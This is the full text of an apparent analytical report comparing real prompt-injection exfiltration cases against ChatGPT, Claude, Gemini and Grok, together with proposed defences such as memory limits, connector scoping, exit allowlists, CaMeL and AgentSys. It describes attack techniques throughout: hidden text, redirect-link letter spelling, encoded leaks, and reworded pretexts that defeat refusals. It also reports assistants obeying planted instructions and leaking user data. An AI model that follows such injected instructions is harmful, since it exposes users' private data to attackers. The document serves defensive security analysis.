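| AgentFlayer, 2025 | Uploaded document | API keys in Google Drive | Image address on Azure | No | The check trusted a domain where anyone can rent space | About ten months from Rehberger's report of the Azure route |
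| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Email | Personal data in Gmail | Page request from OpenAI's servers | No | The browsing tool had no address check | About seven weeks |
| ZombieAgent, 2025 | Shared file, then an email | Mailbox and whatever the user typed | Fixed addresses, opened in order | Yes, planted instructions | The ban on mixing memory and connectors worked in one direction | Under twelve weeks |
| Claude's file service, 2025–2026 | Uploaded document or skill | Past chats; a local folder in Cowork | Upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | No planted note, but Claude searched past chats | The allowlist checked the domain, not the account | No fix on record |
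| ChatGPT's domain lookups, 2026 | Custom GPT or pasted prompt | Uploaded medical file | Lookups from the code sandbox | No | The block on connections did not cover lookups | Fixed 20 February 2026 |
| ChatGPT's software store, 2026 | Shared chat, pasted prompt or custom GPT | Gmail | Notes in a store that other accounts could read | No | Every sandbox could write to the store | Under three months |
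| Lockdown Mode bypass, 2026 | Custom GPT, prompt or shared chat | Messages in the chat | Pop-up window | No | The block on pop-ups missed a second copy of the function | Fixed 18 September 2026 |

In the first seven cases, the payload was in content the user had asked the assistant to read. In the last three, it came through a prompt, a shared chat or a custom GPT, so a rule against trusting files would not have applied.

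### What may write a memory

If the software had refused to save memories in any chat that contained a stranger's text, SpAIware would have failed, because its leak depended on the planted note. Gemini would not have saved the false nickname and age. ZombieAgent and Tenable's attack could still have stolen data during the chat in which they arrived, but not in later ones. The rule would not have affected the six cases that planted no memories.

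Such a rule must define a stranger's text broadly. In Tenable's attack, the instruction to save a memory reached ChatGPT in the output of OpenAI's own browsing model. A rule that covered only uploaded files and web pages would have treated that output as safe.

Newer memory systems make it harder to keep outside text, such as the contents of a poisoned file, out of memory. When a model saves a note by calling a tool, the software can refuse the call. But ChatGPT's newer memory draws on past chats in a background process, which may run long after the user has closed the chat containing the file. OpenAI would have to mark chats that contain outside text and exclude that text, and any replies based on it, from the process.

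The drawback affects people who want the assistant to remember something from a document, such as the flight times in a booking confirmation. The software could show them the exact note and ask before saving it. Most users could tell a flight time from an instruction to open a particular email whenever the user sends a message. They would find it harder to spot a false but plausible brand preference.

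### Whether a stranger's file restricts the rest of the chat

Google and OpenAI both restricted what tools their assistants could use after reading outside text, but the restrictions were too narrow. Gemini's ended with the turn, and ChatGPT's covered only memory, and only after ChatGPT had used a connector.

Some evidence suggests that a restriction should last as long as the text remains in the context. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that in tasks with four tool calls, a payload succeeded 60.5% of the time in the first result, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. The model rereads the payload at every later step, so an early payload has more chances to succeed. Differences between the tasks may also explain part of the gap.

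A restriction lasting the whole chat would have stopped three attacks that began with an uploaded document. ChatGPT could not have searched Google Drive on instructions in Zenity's payload, Claude could not have fetched a past conversation, and Gemini could not have saved facts after the user's "yes". ShadowLeak is harder to prevent this way, because Deep Research was supposed to read both the mailbox and the web. The software would have had to cut off the live web after reading the first email, which defeats much of the purpose of connecting both.

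Limiting each tool separately does not prevent every leak. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system that lets a coding agent take only the actions it has permission for. The paper states that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data. That happened in Claude Cowork, where the user had granted access to the folder and Anthropic had approved its own file service as a destination. To stop the leak, the software would have had to require approval before sending anything out once private files and a stranger's text were in the same context.

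### How much of an account a connector can search

In Zenity's attack, the victim wanted a summary of one uploaded file, but ChatGPT could search the whole connected Drive. If the connection had covered only a folder for that task, ChatGPT could not have retrieved keys stored elsewhere.

Limiting each request to the searches it needs would protect more. Summarising an uploaded file doesn't require searching Drive, Gmail or past chats, so the software could switch those searches off for that request. This would have stopped both Zenity's attack and the theft of Claude conversations. The same kind of limit would have stopped ZombieAgent from opening Gmail each time the user typed something unrelated to email. The software has to set the limits before the model reads the file, because the payload can influence any limits the model chooses afterwards.

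Narrowing an assistant's access reduces how much an attacker can steal, but it does not protect what the assistant can still reach. The Cowork victim had connected only one folder, and the attacker got a loan estimate from it. In Check Point's medical demonstration, the secret was in the PDF the user had uploaded, so limiting connectors would not have helped.

### Which exits existed and who checked them

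OpenAI and Anthropic had rules for outgoing data in nearly every case, but some of the rules covered too little. Others, such as those for Azure and Anthropic's file service, checked who owned a domain rather than who would receive the data.

Tenable found another weakness in approval by domain. ChatGPT's url_safe check always accepted bing.com, and Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to the listed sites. Every site in Bing's index therefore had a link that passed the check. ChatGPT could not add a secret to these links, so Tenable had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT then spelled out a word by including the matching links in its reply, much as ZombieAgent did by opening fixed addresses.

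A strict check on exits would have stopped the data theft in every case but the Gemini attack, which had no exit to close. No single checkpoint would have covered the other nine cases, because the exits were in different places. The user's device fetched the images and opened the pop-up, while OpenAI's servers opened web pages and forwarded domain lookups. The notes in the software store never left OpenAI's systems. A company therefore has to find every exit, since an attacker can use any it misses.

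### What the user saw and could approve

Most of the victims had little to notice beyond a memory notice or a label that appeared after ChatGPT had already read the mail.

Tenable found a bug in how ChatGPT's website displayed code blocks, the boxes in which it shows program code. The website hid anything after the first word on a block's opening line, but ChatGPT still read that text when answering the next message. A view of the exact text in the model's context would have exposed instructions hidden this way, as well as the white text in Zenity's document, but few people would open such a view for an ordinary summary.

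Asking the user for approval works best when the request looks out of place, so it would have helped most against AgentFlayer, the Claude chat theft and the planted memories. It would have helped least against ShadowLeak, because the victim wanted ChatGPT to read the mailbox, and if ChatGPT had asked again before opening the attacker's address, the user would have seen only a string of encoded text.

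### Refusal depends on the wording

None of these choices would matter much if models reliably refused instructions in files. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how much refusals depend on wording. They put a fake secret into a model's context, told the model to protect it, and asked for a summary of a web page. The tools only recorded what the model tried to send. An attack counted as successful only if the model leaked the secret on the poisoned page and protected it on the matching clean one.

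OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of plainly worded attack in all 200 runs. Rahman and Kim then kept the attack's goal but changed the explanation given for it. One page presented the secret as a checksum that the summary needed, and another presented it as a routine setting. GPT-4o leaked the secret in all 20 runs with each page. Across eight pages, including one with the original wording for comparison, it leaked in 40% of runs. Five of the six models tested leaked much more often once the wording changed.

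Small changes in wording also mattered. Five paraphrases of the checksum page had success rates from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. The researchers calculate that an attacker who tries three of them has about a 96% chance of success. That figure applies only to variations on a page already known to work. When they wrote 13 new pages around other pretexts, GPT-4o leaked nothing in 130 runs. Researchers therefore have good reason to withhold their working templates, since attackers could easily adapt one but would find it hard to write their own.

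Removing the order to keep the secret from the model's instructions raised the leak rate on the reworded pages only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference that chance could explain. A broader order not to transmit the secret "in any form" reduced the leak rate to zero in 120 runs. When the researchers listed the forbidden actions without that phrase, the rate was 48.8%, so a developer could lose the protection by editing one sentence.

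GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist known attacks better. Wen and colleagues tested models without any added defence on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injected text. Attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time against GPT-4o, 36.9% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7.8% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.8% against GPT-5.1. These models are no longer the newest either, and the comparison used one well-known attack. In *Hidden in Memory*, GPT-5.5 looked similarly safe until the researchers replaced an older payload with a new one.

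A low rate against a fixed attack is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle an attacker who adjusts the wording. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* cites research in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. Rahman and Kim also tested SecAlign, a published method of training models to ignore instructions in data. The trained model resisted a standard injection in all 20 runs but leaked the secret in 32.5% of runs on the reworded pages.

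The ChatGPT website leaked nothing in 48 valid attempts, although the same pages had made GPT-4o leak through the API. The website's true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4%. Rahman and Kim checked only ChatGPT's visible reply for the secret and used no connector, so their test doesn't cover an attack like Zenity's. They also couldn't tell whether a newer model, a filter or a stricter system prompt explained the difference between the website and the API.

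A second model used only to detect attacks may catch those that the main model misses. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini flagged all 80 poisoned pages and no clean ones, but the researchers had specified which behaviour it should look for. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an encrypted payload, unreadable to filters, that made xAI's Grok leak chat data. Adversa, which sells protection for AI agents, reported the attack in June and says it still worked on 19 August.

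Checking outgoing text has a similar weakness. Rahman and Kim built a guard that searched outgoing messages for the secret, but it missed the secret in several simple encodings. Adding decoders for those encodings brought the leak rate to zero, but a simple letter substitution that the guard couldn't decode got through every time. ShadowLeak had used encoding in the same way.

An allowlist blocked every attack in the study because it checked only the destination, whatever the content. The experiment had one trusted host, and the attacker could not read its records. Attackers could read records on Azure and Anthropic's file service, so this result does not carry over to an allowlist that includes shared services.

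### A browsing model without secrets

If a model can't be trusted to refuse malicious instructions, a company can keep private data away from whichever model reads text from strangers. OpenAI had done this with SearchGPT, ChatGPT's browsing model. Tenable confirmed this with a test in which SearchGPT ignored a stored memory that asked for emojis in every reply.

Tenable's blog comment bypassed this division because SearchGPT's summary became part of the conversation. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT treated the instructions in the summary as something it had written itself. Unlike SearchGPT, ChatGPT had access to the user's memories, and it could leak them by displaying images.

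Tenable demonstrated the version that planted a lasting memory only on GPT-4o. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI has fixed some of the seven problems Tenable found, but does not specify which ones.

The separation protected SearchGPT's side of the system but left the return path open. A stronger version would keep text from the page-reading model away from any model that has both secrets and tools. Rahman and Kim tested something close to this, with one model choosing the action without seeing the page and another summarising the page without seeing the secret. None of the reworded pages caused a leak, and the summaries covered the main points of nine out of ten clean pages. But each run ended after one step, so the experiment did not test attacks like Tenable's, which took effect at the user's next message.

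### Following data from its source to its destination

Another approach is to record where each piece of data came from and check the record before the assistant uses it. *AgentArmor* (2025) states the usual rule in terms of two levels, confidentiality (how private data is) and integrity (how far the system can trust it). Data may move from a source to a destination only if both conditions hold:

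confidentiality(source) ≤ confidentiality(destination)

integrity(source) ≥ integrity(destination)

The first condition stops API keys in a private Drive from going into an image address that a stranger can read, and the second stops text in an uploaded file from becoming a trusted memory. The software can apply both without judging whether a passage sounds malicious, but it needs correct labels. For example, Azure would still have passed if someone had labelled it as private.

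The labels also have to cover choices based on private data. ZombieAgent's addresses contained no private data, but ChatGPT used a secret to decide which ones to open. A system that labels only copied text would miss this leak.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines such labels with separate models. If a user uploads a poisoned file and types "summarise this file", the process runs as follows:

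1. A planning model sees the request but not the file. It writes a short program with three steps: read the file, have it summarised and show the result.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and labels the file's text with its source.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and writes the summary. The payload can distort the summary but cannot add a step to the program.
4. The summary keeps its label. If the program tried to send the summary somewhere, the software would first check whether the data may go there.
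5. The user receives the summary, and the planning model never reads it.

Zenity's attack would fail at the third step, because the program contains no Drive search and the model that reads the payload can't start one. Tenable's method would also fail as long as the planning model didn't read the summary. That restriction is awkward in a chat, because the user's next question may well be about the summary.

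In a comparison by Wen and colleagues using GPT-4o-mini, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 30.0% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent. It also used more than seven times as many tokens. CaMeL is a rival to Wen and colleagues' own design. GPT-4o-mini is a small model that may struggle to write CaMeL's programs, so a stronger model would probably complete more tasks.

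Their own design, AgentSys, lets the main model see a little of what the file contains. The same request goes through these steps:

1. The main model calls the tool that reads the file. Before seeing any of the text, it states what it wants back, such as a title and a summary.
2. The file's text goes to a temporary worker model, which doesn't see the conversation or even the user's request.
3. If the payload makes the worker try to send or change something, another model compares that action with the user's original request. This checking model does not see the file.
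4. If it refuses, a further model removes passages that look like instructions, and the worker tries again. After a limited number of attempts, the worker reports an error.
5. The worker returns its answer as a set of labelled fields. The software checks the format, and the main model uses the fields to write the reply.

AgentSys controls where the file's text can go, but unlike CaMeL, it doesn't attach a lasting source label to each value. The table compares AgentSys with undefended agents on AgentDojo. All figures are percentages.

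| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, AgentSys | Attacks successful, undefended | Attacks successful, AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5 | 64.4 | 30.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 76.7 | 51.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.3 | 84.1 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5 | 72.7 | 36.9 | 4.1 |

AgentSys reduced the number of tasks completed with GPT-4o-mini from 66 to 64 out of 97. Wen and colleagues emphasise a slight improvement, but their overall figure gives equal weight to four areas of different sizes. In the largest, which involves email, calendars and files and has 40 of the tasks, the completion rate fell from 82.5% to 67.5%. With GPT-5.1, completed tasks fell from 82 to 72, a considerable loss for a model that already resisted this attack fairly well. AgentSys also used about four times as many tokens as the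 undefended agent with GPT-4o-mini.

Summaries are difficult for AgentSys because one of the returned fields has to contain free text. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that such a field can carry instructions back to the main model. The checking model doesn't review the main model's own tool calls, so an instruction that reached the main model would be less likely to be blocked. When Wen and colleagues designed attacks for this route, the success rate with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.8% to 2.1% overall, and to 6.9% on banking tasks.

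The checking model also does not check tools that only read. AgentSys uses a language model to sort tools into those that read and those that act, and treats unclear cases as tools that act. If that model classed opening a web page as reading, an attack like ShadowLeak could send data out unchecked.

These results cover only payloads that work within one task. AgentDojo does not test whether an assistant saves a payload and follows its instructions in a later chat, so the results don't show how either design would handle a planted memory.

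### What users lose through separation

People connect a mailbox so that the assistant can act on the emails in it. To find restaurants near a user's hotel, Gemini first has to learn from an email where the user is staying. If the planning model isn't allowed to read the email, it can't adjust its plan to anything unexpected in it.

*PlanGuard* (2026), which describes another design with an isolated planner, gives the example "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can confirm that the user wants to make a payment, but it can't check the amount or the recipient, which appear only in the email. If the software accepts those values, it may pay a forged bill. If it rejects them, the user has to enter them by hand and gains little from the assistant.

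Two other papers measure this loss of usefulness. *CapLite* (2026) tests a defence for small models that stops values from outside text from filling in sensitive details of an action. Without this check, the agents completed 5.6 percentage points more tasks, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. The complete system finished only about a quarter of the tasks, so 5.6 points is a large difference. *ROPE* (2026) reports that PFI, a defence with a fixed boundary between trusted and untrusted sources, lost two-thirds of the tasks that an undefended agent completed on the AgentDyn benchmark.

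*ROPE* proposes using the user's request to determine which values may come from which source. A request to pay an emailed bill would let the email supply the amount, but a request for a summary would not let a file supply any payment details. This recovers some of the lost usefulness, but it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, since the user has authorised the assistant to rely on the email.

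A useful standard also has to permit disclosures the user wants, such as revealing when they are free by accepting a meeting invitation. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent passes if both would reveal the meeting time, but fails if only it would reveal an API key. This test assumes that the plan itself reveals only what the user wants.

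The objection that separation makes assistants less useful is strong for work across a mailbox but much weaker for a single file. SpAIware, the Gemini trigger, AgentFlayer and the theft of Claude chats could all begin with a request to summarise or analyse a document. An assistant can do that without connectors, past chats, saved memories or newly written addresses. A company could isolate unfamiliar files by default and let the user lift the restriction for one chat, for instance to compare a new contract with older ones in Drive.

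When an assistant researches a mailbox, outside content is not as easy to separate from private data, because anyone can send an email that the assistant will read alongside private ones. For an attack like ShadowLeak, it is more practical to let the assistant read the mail but block its live web requests until the user starts a new chat, although the user would then have to do the web research separately.
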